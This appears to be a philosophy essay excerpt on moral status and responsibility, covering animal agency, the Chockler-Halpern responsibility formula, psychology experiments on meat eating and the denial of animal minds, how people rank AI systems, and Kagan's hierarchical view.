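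The dog only needs to be reliably sensitive to what makes the situation bad. It doesn't need to think "this is bad" or examine its own motives. A moral agent, by contrast, understands what it is doing, what will probably follow, and how to evaluate the result. Rowlands accepts that this understanding comes in degrees, but he thinks animals have so little that we wouldn't normally call them moral agents. In IAI's interview *Animal Morality*, he calls it silly that medieval courts tried animals and executed those they found guilty.

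Delon doubts that Rowlands can credit animals with moral motives and still deny that they are responsible. According to the prominent Quality of Will theory, a person is responsible for an action if it expresses good will, ill will or indifference. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery because Jim is his friend, although he believes this is wrong. Many people praise him, so it seems that someone can deserve credit for acting for the right reason without knowing that it is right. The dog in Chile may have done the same. Rowlands then has to accept that some animals are responsible, or say that their motives are less moral than he claimed. Ring, in *The Moral Agency of Animals*, also thinks Rowlands is wrong to deny animals responsibility, because Rowlands asks for a kind of moral autonomy that is only an ideal for some humans.

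Rowlands distinguishes having moral motives from being responsible, and defends the distinction with the case of two ten-year-old English boys who murdered two-year-old James Bulger in 1993. He thinks the boys' motives were plainly evil but that they were too young to be responsible. Delon answers that a court convicted them and that children become moral agents gradually. The case is therefore weak evidence for a sharp line between the two.

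One compromise is to hold the dog slightly responsible. Delon finds this attractive in theory but doubts that people could keep their reactions slight, since they already blame small children too much. He prefers to separate judging an animal's character from holding it accountable. We might call a dog brave or vicious without demanding that it answer to us for what it did, so an animal could score well for character without being accountable at all.

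Some philosophers think that animals are accountable to one another. Asia Ferrin points to apparent resentment and forgiveness within groups, and Dorna Behdadi argues that the way dogs and their relatives play shows that they hold each other to shared norms. A dog might then be accountable to its playmates for biting too hard, but not to the farmer for chasing her sheep. This kind of accountability doesn't give a single ranking across species, because we can't say how accountable the dog is without saying to whom.

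### A formula for causal share

There is an exact measure of something called responsibility. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the idea that an act causes an outcome if the outcome wouldn't have happened without it. That works for an election won by 6 votes to 5, in which each vote for the winner was decisive. If the result was 11 to 0, no single vote made a difference, and yet the voters surely caused the victory between them. So Chockler and Halpern count how many other things would have to change before the act became decisive. If k is the smallest such number,

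degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

In the 11 to 0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides, making the result 6 to 5, before a given vote for the winner became decisive. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In the 6 to 5 election, k is 0, and each voter in the majority has a degree of 1. In a vote of 1,001 to 0, each voter has a degree of 1/501. Anything that isn't a cause of the outcome, including a vote for the loser, has a degree of 0.

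The degrees of responsibility in a vote need not add up to 1. The eleven voters' degrees add up to 11/6, and the six voters' to 6. A later paper, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), warns that the degree does not act like a probability, although it lies between 0 and 1. The voters' order depends on k, but how far apart their degrees are depends on the formula. If we used 1/(k + 1)² instead, every voter would keep the same rank, but the 1/6 would become 1/36. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure matches "at a qualitative level" how people allocate responsibility, which supports the order more than the numbers.

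To find k, we also need a causal model, which lists the relevant events and how they depend on each other. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Both are perfect shots, but Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle.

| Model | Suzy | Billy |
|---|---|---|
| Includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Also includes whose rock hit the bottle | 1 | 0 |
| The same, but rules out the possibility that Billy throws and misses | 1/2 | 0 |

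In the first model, Suzy's throw becomes decisive after one change, supposing that Billy doesn't throw, and the same holds for Billy, so each scores 1/2. In the second, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. The bottle would then have survived without Suzy's throw, so her k is 0. But this means imagining that Billy, who never misses, would have missed if Suzy hadn't thrown. The third model rules that out, and Suzy's score returns to 1/2. The arithmetic is exact in each model, but Suzy's score depends on which model we choose.

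Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, as the agent's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations she thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely she thought each one was. If ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and only one has live bullets, that marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But if each thinks that all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, they all have a degree of blame of 1/10. A doctor who kills a patient with a drug may have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a degree of blame of 0, if he had no idea that the drug was dangerous. If he should have known, and we use the beliefs he ought to have had, his degree of blame is high. So we have to choose which beliefs to use, as well as which model.

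Even this doesn't measure fitness for blame. Suppose the gate has two bolts, and the sheep escape because the farmer drew one and the goat drew the other. Each act was decisive, so the farmer and the goat each have a degree of 1. The blame measure takes foresight into account, so it gives the goat 0, since the goat expected nothing to happen to the sheep. But it leaves out moral understanding. Suppose the latch had opened the gate on its own, after its software calculated a 90% chance that this would let the sheep out. If we treat that calculation as the latch's belief, its degree of blame is 0.9, though it has no idea why sheep on a road are a bad thing.

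Chockler and Halpern don't claim that their formula measures moral responsibility. They leave out an agent's intentions and alternatives, and say that both seem necessary for moral questions. They also use the formula to check computer programs, whose states nobody would blame for anything. If a program has to reach a certain condition at least once, and reaches it in three different states, each state has a degree of responsibility of 1/3.

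The formula also scores individual acts rather than entities. The same voter can have a degree of 1 in one election and 1/6 in the next. To rank the farmer above the goat in general, we would have to combine their scores for everything they had ever done, and the formula doesn't include a way to do that.

### Owed much, answerable for nothing

If we now put responsibility borne beside moral status, the two orders don't match. The table assumes that only sentient beings have moral status.

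| Entity | What we owe it for its own sake | What it can answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Adult human | A great deal | Most of what she does |
| Infant | A great deal | Nothing |
| Frog | Something, if it feels pain | Nothing |
| Company | Nothing | Its products and promises, at least in law |

The infant ranks above the company in the second column and below it in the third, so no single ranking by "ethical responsibility" could give both results.

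One way to align the ranking by responsibility borne with the ranking by what entities are owed is to deny that we owe animals rights. The ethicist Tibor Machan argued in 1991 that rights have no place among non-humans because theirs is "the world in which moral responsibility is for all practical purposes absent". O'Callaghan-Brown (2020), in *Why the contemporary view of the relationship between AI's moral status and rights is wrong*, quotes him as an example of the view that only moral agents have moral status. O'Callaghan-Brown also notes that accounts based on self-consciousness or autonomy have trouble with infants and coma patients. Machan's view has the same trouble, since infants bear no moral responsibility.

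A defender could say that infants will become responsible, or that they belong to a responsible species. But then the infant's rights don't come from its own responsibility. The argument also confuses the holder of a right with the bearer of the matching duty. If the farmer's baby has a right not to be hurt, the adults around it, not the baby, have to understand and respect that right. The same could be true of the goat, so Machan needs a further reason why only those who can have duties can have rights.

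### Status for reducing suffering

Braus (2025), in *Moral status, suffering, and compassion*, bases moral status on an entity's capacity to suffer and how reliably it reduces suffering overall. He ranks honeybees above mosquitoes, though the two may be about equally sentient, because bees pollinate plants that feed many other creatures, while mosquitoes spread disease. He thinks humans as a species deserve a much higher status than other animals because they have an unusually broad instinct for compassion. But individual humans vary, and a violent psychopath can rank below a guide dog, or even below things that feel nothing.

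A bee doesn't understand what pollination does for anyone and can't answer for it. So although Braus discusses compassion and moral agency, his second criterion measures the expected consequences of an entity's existence. This is closer to a share in causing outcomes than to moral responsibility.

Braus argues that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, has to count this, or she will end up approving of actions that increase suffering. In a lifeboat, for example, people would keep a doctor longer than a farmer because the doctor can help the others. But a consequentialist can reach that conclusion without giving the doctor a higher status. If saving the doctor would also save two other passengers, the choice is between saving three lives and saving one. If the doctor and the farmer were instead in equal pain, with one dose of painkiller and no effects on anyone else, the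 results would be the same whoever got it, so Braus's argument would give the doctor no priority. His notion of status is largely usefulness to others, whereas moral status is how much someone counts for her own sake.

Braus could answer that raising the status of those who help would encourage compassion, and he hopes his theory might have this effect on future AI. That would be a reason to link status to conduct, but only for beings that can change their conduct in response, which excludes the bees.

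Braus applies the second criterion to infants indirectly. He argues that they should rank above animals because ranking them together would distress the infants' parents, carers and even strangers. An infant's status then depends on other people's feelings. Braus says that such humans always have these relationships, but a baby whom everyone had forgotten would seem to lose its advantage over an animal, and a much-loved pet should rank above a stray.

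Negative status is the most troubling part of the theory. In the formula value = s × w, a psychopath with a status of −0.5 who suffered 10 units of pain would contribute −0.5 × −10 = 5, so hurting him would be good in itself. Braus doesn't want this, and says that any intervention has to cause the least suffering possible for everyone involved. But if the psychopath's suffering still counts against hurting him, negative status adds nothing to the ordinary case for locking up dangerous people. Braus also considers the objection that governments could use the theory against prisoners, dissidents or minorities, and replies that status depends on behaviour, not group membership. That helps only if the people assigning status are fair, and he admits that well-informed people can disagree about how reliably someone reduces suffering.

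People do seem to rank animals partly in this way. Delon cites a study by Jared Piazza, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin, who found that people grant less moral standing to animals they see as harmful, regardless of the animals' intelligence or sentience. Braus might welcome the finding as support for his theory, but a wolf that kills lambs feels no less pain in a trap than one that doesn't. Delon sees the finding as a reason for caution, because if people came to see wolves and coyotes as immoral, they might treat them even worse than they do now.

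### Blaming the machine

A similar mistake can benefit the people who make machines. Barrow warns in *Thinking unwise* that if moral status and responsibility are linked, a robot's producers could use a wrongly ascribed status to shift the blame onto the robot. The company that made the latch might say that the latch had "decided" to open the gate. We can't fine a latch or make it apologise, so the farmer would have nobody to hold to account.

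Calling the latch a cause doesn't have to excuse anyone. If the gate would have stayed shut had the company not sold faulty software, the company's decision to sell it has a degree of responsibility of 1. The latch's action also has a degree of 1. The degrees don't have to add up to 1, so the latch's degree doesn't reduce the company's. Floridi and Sanders could also call the latch evil, in their sense, and still hold its makers responsible.

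But a company could use the same formula to dilute blame among its staff. If one manager approved the software, she has a degree of responsibility of 1. If eleven managers approved it unanimously when a majority would have been enough, each has a degree of 1/6, even if none of them read the test results. With thirteen managers, each would have 1/7. The company's own degree stays at 1, which is a practical reason to treat organisations as answerable. But if Véliz is right that accountability requires sentience, the company can be accountable only through its people. We would then have to ask what each manager should have known and could have done, as the lawyer asked about the doctor, and not just how many voted.

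## Whether rankings follow evidence or convenience

A company that blames its gate latch for losing sheep has an obvious interest in ranking the latch highly as an agent. Critics suspect that rankings of moral status are often self-serving in a similar way, and that people rank pigs low because they want to eat them. The charge is both that people rank other beings to suit their own interests and that a graded criterion makes this easier than a flat one, under which every being that qualifies counts equally.

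We can test whether a ranking follows convenience by changing what people use an animal for while keeping the animal the same. If its rank changes, the animal's properties did not cause the change. Psychologists have run several experiments of this kind.

### Beef, lamb and apples

Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, gave people either dried beef or dried nuts to eat and then asked them about a cow. Those who had eaten beef gave the cow a lower moral status and felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general. Eating beef also indirectly made them less inclined to credit the cow with the mental states it would need to suffer. Neither food provided any information about cows, so evidence can't explain the difference. However, direct replications are hard to find, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on this experiment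 alone.

Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, ran three more tests of the same idea. In the first, 71 Australian psychology students rated 32 animals on ten mental capacities, such as fear, memory and planning. After excluding eight vegetarians, the researchers found that the more mind the students attributed to an animal, the less willing they were to eat it (a correlation of −0.42, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship) and the more wrong they thought eating it would be (0.80).

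That result alone doesn't show bias, because people who followed the evidence would produce it too. Someone who refuses to eat dolphin may do so because she thinks dolphins have rich minds. To test whether seeing an animal as food also makes people attribute less mind to it, Bastian and colleagues showed 66 meat-eating students pictures of a cow and a sheep. A caption said one animal would move to another paddock and eat grass, and the other would go to an abattoir and end up in supermarkets. The students rated both animals on fifteen mental capacities, from 1 to 7, and rated the animal bound for the abattoir slightly lower.

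In the last experiment, 120 students rated a cow or a sheep and later wrote an essay on how meat gets from the farm to the shops. Half expected to taste roast beef or lamb afterwards, and the other half expected apples. With the food in front of them, they then rated the other animal. The students who expected apples rated it almost the same as the first, but those who expected meat rated it lower.

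Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the first two studies with 959 American meat-eaters. Both replications met the criteria for success that the team had set before collecting data. The correlations were nearly the same as before, at −0.45 and 0.83. The effect of mentioning the abattoir was smaller, at 0.30 standard deviations instead of 0.40.

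| Experiment | First animal's mind | Second animal's mind |
|---|---|---|
| Paddock, then abattoir (Bastian and colleagues) | 4.30 | 4.08 |
| Paddock, then abattoir (Jacobs and colleagues) | 4.81 | 4.66 |
| Expecting apples (Bastian and colleagues) | 4.40 | 4.38 |
| Expecting meat (Bastian and colleagues) | 4.31 | 4.03 |

The paddock experiment has a weakness that the replication kept. The animal bound for the abattoir always came second, so if people simply give lower ratings the second time, perhaps out of boredom, the results would look the same. The apple group is the best answer to this, since its ratings hardly fell. But Jacobs and colleagues didn't repeat that experiment, so the best evidence that people's own plans to eat meat affect their judgment comes from a single study of 120 students. (*Who Denies Animal Mind in Response to the Meat Paradox?* (2024) reports that extensions of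 the work have found broadly similar results.)

The effects are also small. In the replication, mentioning the abattoir lowered an animal's rating by 0.15 points, while the average ratings of the 32 animals had a standard deviation of 0.76. A shift of that size might swap two neighbours in the ranking, but it wouldn't lower a cow to the level of a snail. Bastian and colleagues suggest that a lifetime of eating meat could have a larger effect, because people who have often had to quiet their discomfort may come to see farm animals as relatively mindless. Their experiments can't measure this, since everyone in both groups already ate meat.

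The bias can also arise without a personal motive. Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011), in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, had people read about an animal in a distant country. Calling the animal food lowered its perceived capacity to suffer, which in turn reduced people's moral concern. Saying that it was killed, or that humans were responsible for its death, didn't have this effect. The readers presumably had no plans to eat the animal, so the word "food" may work partly through habit.

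### Clever pigs

People can also reach a convenient ranking by accepting the evidence about an animal's mind and then ignoring it. In *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less*, Piazza and Loughnan (2016) first asked 59 Americans to imagine that scientists on another planet had discovered creatures called trablans, which nobody had ever eaten. Some participants read that trablans used tools and could memorise patterns, and others read that they failed at even simple tasks. One of the scientists then proposed hunting them for food. Of those who read about clever trablans, 93.5% voted against the hunt, compared with 60.7% of the others. Participants' own diets made little difference.

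People do seem to think that intelligence matters to an animal's moral standing. Piazza and Loughnan gave British participants the same information about pigs, tapirs or trablans, which are fictional animals from a distant planet. Participants read either that the animal compared well with dogs in intelligence or that it was inferior to them. They also read that people farm the animal for food, with pigs farmed in the West, tapirs in Asia and South America, and trablans on their own planet. Among the 143 participants who remained after the study excluded people who didn't eat pork and a few incomplete answers, intelligence raised the moral standing of tapirs and trablans but not of pigs.

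The participants hadn't rejected the information. Those who read that pigs were clever rated their intelligence at 5.55 out of 7, about the same as the 5.62 that others gave to tapirs described as clever. In a further study, meat-eaters expected that learning about pigs' intelligence would lead to high moral concern, but their own concern remained low when they learned about it.

The finding about pigs is less secure than the one about trablans. With 143 people divided among six groups, each group had only about 24, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. People may also have had a settled opinion of pigs but none of tapirs, and a paragraph of new information usually changes a new opinion more than an old one. Running the experiment with horses, which British people know well but rarely eat, would help separate the effect of settled opinions from the effect of eating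 the animal.

*Man's best friends*, a survey of attitudes to using animals, found a similar mismatch. People were generally less willing to support using a species the more mind they thought it had. But they approved of eating pigs, chickens and fish more than their beliefs about those animals' minds would predict, and they were reluctant to eat some species that people in Britain don't usually eat, even though they thought those species had less mind.

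Defenders of graded status answer the charge of convenience by pointing to measurable properties. That is a good answer to someone who underrates a cow's mind because she is about to eat beef, since researchers can test the cow. But it doesn't help with someone who agrees that pigs are clever and gives that no moral weight. If she also thinks that intelligence should protect the fictional trablans, she is applying her own criterion inconsistently, even though she is right about how clever pigs are.

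### A human-like body and good behaviour

Irrelevant influences can also affect how people rank robots. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) showed 1,163 participants descriptions of AI systems that varied on eleven features, and asked how wrong it would be to harm each system. This design, called a conjoint experiment, let them estimate how much each feature contributed to the participants' judgments. All eleven made harming the AI seem worse, and a human-like body had one of the largest effects.

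Pasandi and Pasandi single out four influential features from this study: a physical body, helpful behaviour towards others, autonomous decisions and the expression of emotion. They take the result to support their relational framework, because it suggests that the public already judges AI by how it behaves and relates to people, not by whether anyone has verified that it is conscious. The study does suggest that many people would find such a framework natural. But if a company ran the same program in a robot with a face and in a grey box under a desk, people who thought it worse to harm the robot would be ranking the two by their casing.

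A company decides how its machine looks and sounds, and it may choose whatever is most profitable. Mikeda discusses Replika, a companion app designed for lasting emotional relationships. She finds no credible evidence in its architecture that it feels anything good or bad, although it produces empathetic replies and many users believe their companions are conscious. A manufacturer that wanted its machines to seem unfeeling could give them flat voices and no faces, so that nobody would object to how it used them.

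*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes earlier research in which people credited AI systems with a moderate capacity to plan and act but little capacity to feel. People also thought the systems were moderately capable of doing right or wrong but hardly capable of being wronged. These views may be correct, but they are also convenient for the systems' owners, who can use them to blame a machine without owing it anything.

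### The floor and the stairway

Defenders of a flat criterion often think of it as giving everybody the same moral standing, whereas a graded criterion gives some beings higher standing than others. The flat criterion appeals to people who believe that any moral hierarchy among human beings is wrong. With a graded criterion, somebody has to decide which trait earns a higher rank. Philosophers might choose intelligence, but people with power could choose wealth, military strength or beauty, and rank everyone who lacks it lower.

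The usual cautionary example is Aristotle, who thought that some human beings were slaves by nature and that slavery was the best life they were capable of. He didn't claim that they had no moral importance. Feudal societies also gave serfs some claims, though lords had greater ones. Such arrangements can last for centuries, partly because the people at the top can truthfully say that they don't treat those at the bottom as worthless.

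A defender of graded rankings can reply that a single threshold leaves some beings out entirely, and that people have done terrible things to those they excluded. The Holocaust is an example of exclusion, not of a mistake about someone's exact rank. A chicken might count a little in a graded ranking but for nothing if it falls below the threshold. The defender can add that different capacities may support different claims. Someone who can't make promises or cooperate may have no part in the duties that depend on cooperation, but her pain still matters. We would have good reason not to torture a baby even if we had never learned that babies grow into adults, and we have the same reason not to torture an animal with a similar mind.

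A single threshold for equal moral status risks leaving someone out, while a graded ranking risks placing someone too low. History contains appalling examples of both mistakes, and neither system is obviously safer in general. Their relative safety also depends on where the threshold is set. Serfs are protected whether the threshold is sentience or being human, but pigs are protected only if it is sentience.

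Small distortions are probably easier to hide in a graded ranking than in one with a single cutoff. A farmer who accepts sentience as the cutoff and wants to ignore his pigs has to claim that they feel nothing, and anyone who has heard a pig scream will doubt him. In a graded ranking, he only has to lower their score from 0.3 to 0.2, and hardly anyone could prove him wrong.

Convenience can still bias a flat criterion, because a unitarian also has to estimate how much an animal suffers. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a pig suffers 10 units of pain, that an unbiased hierarchist would give it a moral status of 0.4, and that self-interest makes people underestimate both quantities by a quarter. The unitarian will count the pain as 7.5 instead of 10, a loss of 25%. The hierarchist will count it as 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.25 instead of 4, a loss of 44%, because the bias affects the estimates of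 both pain and status.

This supports a limited form of the critics' second claim, because a graded criterion adds one more number that people can skew in their own interest. It doesn't follow that we should drop the number, because if moral status comes in degrees, the unitarian's figure of 7.5 is further from the truth than the hierarchist's 2.25.

### Why a convenient ranking can still be true

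A chef who sells live oysters would probably say that they feel nothing whether or not it was true, so his opinion is poor evidence. But he may well be right, and showing that he is wrong would take evidence about oysters, not just about his profits.

His bias also makes an admission that oysters feel pain much stronger evidence than a denial, because an admission goes against his interests. Suppose we initially think oysters are as likely to feel pain as not. If they don't, there is a 95% chance that the chef will say so. If they do, there is still an 80% chance that he will say they don't. His denial would then raise the probability that they feel nothing only from 50% to 54% (0.95 ÷ 1.75), while an admission would raise the probability that they feel pain from 50% to 80% (0.20 ÷ 0.25).

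We can apply the same reasoning to our own intuitions. *Moral uncertainty and the farming of human-pig chimeras* considers animals that are part human and part pig, which scientists might farm for purposes other than food. Most people would hesitate to treat a chimera as they treat a pig. The article argues that we have good reason to distrust our intuitions about ordinary pigs because a powerful bias may have shaped them, and that our intuitions about chimeras are probably free of this bias because nobody yet thinks of chimeras as food. It tentatively concludes that we should regard the moral status of both animals as uncertain. If we take precautions with chimeras, we should take them with pigs too, which would mean giving up pig farming for food until we were confident that pigs have at most minimal moral status.

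The article also notes that people may be biased in the other direction and overrate chimeras for being partly human. Removing the influence of convenience therefore doesn't make a judgment unbiased. No one has ever eaten a trablan, for example, but people may sympathise with it because it sounds like a film character.

### What would show independence

Critics and defenders could agree on two signs that a ranking doesn't merely serve the people who made it:

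- They fixed the criterion before they knew how each animal would score.
- The criterion sometimes gives results that its users would rather not have, and they accept those results.

In their own experiment, Jacobs and colleagues decided in advance what would count as a successful replication. People who rank animals could similarly write down which abilities matter, how much weight each deserves and what evidence would move an animal up or down before they look at the animals. If the British pork-eaters had agreed beforehand that intelligence raises moral status, they would have had to give pigs a higher status along with tapirs or explain why not.

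A criterion fixed in advance may still be rigged. Humans know without testing that they would rank first in language, so they could choose it as the criterion beforehand and still appear fair. Tall people could do the same with height in the society where height determines status. So the unwelcome results matter as well.

We can recognise an unwelcome result only if we know what the ranking's users want, and they want different things. A high score for shrimps is awkward for a shrimp farmer, while a low score may be awkward for a vegan who has campaigned for them. Some critics suspect the Moral Weight Project of a bias in favour of animals, and Jacobs and colleagues suggest that vegetarians might be motivated to see more mind in farmed animals. A ranking would be more convincing if farmers and vegans had agreed on the criterion and each had to accept some results they disliked.

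A ranking can be independent of anyone's interests and still be wrong. Drawing the order of the animals from a hat would favour nobody, but the result would have no moral significance. Showing that a criterion is independent removes a reason to distrust it, but someone still has to argue that it is morally relevant.

Mikeda's thresholds for AI partly meet the first condition. She thinks some current systems already reach the lowest threshold on some dimensions, which gives their developers a few duties, and she also sets out duties for much stronger evidence. A developer that adopted the scheme now would commit to those further duties before it knew what its next product would be like. But her two rules for combining the evidence can put the same system at different stages, so a developer that also assessed the evidence could pick the cheaper stage.

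### Lobsters in Britain and rats in America

Two laws show the difference between ranking animals by criteria and ranking them by how people use them. Before Britain passed its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, the government commissioned a review of the evidence for sentience in decapods, such as crabs and lobsters, and cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid. The reviewers, led by Jonathan Birch, used eight criteria, including whether painkillers change an animal's response to injury and whether it weighs the threat of harm against the chance of a reward. They proposed that if there is a realistic possibility that an animal is sentient, decisions that affect it should take its sentience into account. Mikeda cites the Act, which covers decapods and cephalopods as well as vertebrates, as proof that such precautionary reasoning can become enforceable policy.

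The reviewers were experts who must have known many of the studies' results before they chose their criteria. But they stated the criteria, so anyone can check whether lobsters or other animals meet them. The result was also inconvenient for people who sell or eat lobster, though only mildly, because the Act doesn't forbid boiling lobsters alive. It set up a committee to report on whether ministers have properly considered how their policies affect animals' welfare. We might have learned more about the criteria's independence if the result had required people to give up more.

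The US Animal Welfare Act covers many warm-blooded animals used in research, including hamsters and guinea pigs, but excludes rats, mice and birds bred for research. Observatory's *The Paradox of How We Relate to the Intelligence and Emotions* objects that the Act doesn't protect mice, rats and chickens even though they are intelligent and show empathy. Breeding a rat for research doesn't make it less sensitive, and no known difference between rats and hamsters would justify protecting only the hamsters. The Act fails as a ranking of moral status because an animal's legal position can change when nothing has changed except what people want it for.

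A supporter of excluding laboratory rats and mice from the US Animal Welfare Act could say that the exclusion was never meant as a ranking. Rats and mice make up most of the mammals in laboratories, and inspecting them all would cost a great deal. Research funded by the US Public Health Service also falls under a separate policy that covers all vertebrates, so many of the excluded animals have some protection. These financial and administrative reasons may be good ones, but they don't support the claim that a laboratory rat's pain matters less than a hamster's, and neither does the fact that the law treats the two animals differently.

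### Kagan's inconvenient verdict

Kagan looks like a counterexample to the charge of convenience, because he ranks animals below people but condemns the way people treat them. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, he says he has "considerable misgivings" about arguing for hierarchy because he is afraid readers will think it justifies that treatment. He calls our present treatment of animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions" and thinks they count for far more than we usually recognise.

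His position is at least consistent. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a chicken suffers 200 units over her life on a crowded farm, and that her meat provides four meals, each giving someone 1 unit more pleasure than the vegetarian alternative. If we compare only these two things, a unitarian will condemn the farm, because 200 is more than 4. A hierarchist will condemn it too if the chicken's status is more than 4 ÷ 200 = 0.02 of a person's. So he could give chickens a twentieth of a person's status and still find the farm indefensible.

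However, someone who put the chicken at 0.01 could defend the farm, and Kagan's list ranks the levels but doesn't specify how much each one counts. He warns that his book doesn't contain the arguments needed to show that our treatment of animals is unjustifiable. He says we would first need a detailed hierarchical theory to work them out, and we are very far from having one. He grants that unitarians have an easier time condemning current practice, since nobody could think we already treat animals as morality requires us to treat people.

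This weakens the case for his independence. An unwelcome result is good evidence that a criterion is independent if the criterion produced it, but Kagan's criterion hasn't yet produced his condemnation of farming. He seems to believe that any acceptable hierarchy must be consistent with that condemnation. If a finished theory put chickens at 0.01 and implied that the farms were acceptable, he would presumably reject the theory. His ranking would then follow a verdict he had already reached, even though that verdict is inconvenient for people who want cheap chicken.

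Kagan accepts some other unwelcome results of his theory: it allows for beings with a higher status than ours, and it puts severely impaired humans below ordinary adults. He softens the second result with modal personhood, which raises a human who could have been a person above an animal with a similar mind. A critic could complain that he changed the criterion when he saw that it ranked some humans low. Kagan could reply that philosophers have to test principles against cases and revise them, and that he still ranks impaired humans lower than most of his readers would like. That seems a fair defence, but a reader checking the revision for bias could ask whether Kagan would have thought of it if it had helped only non-human animals.
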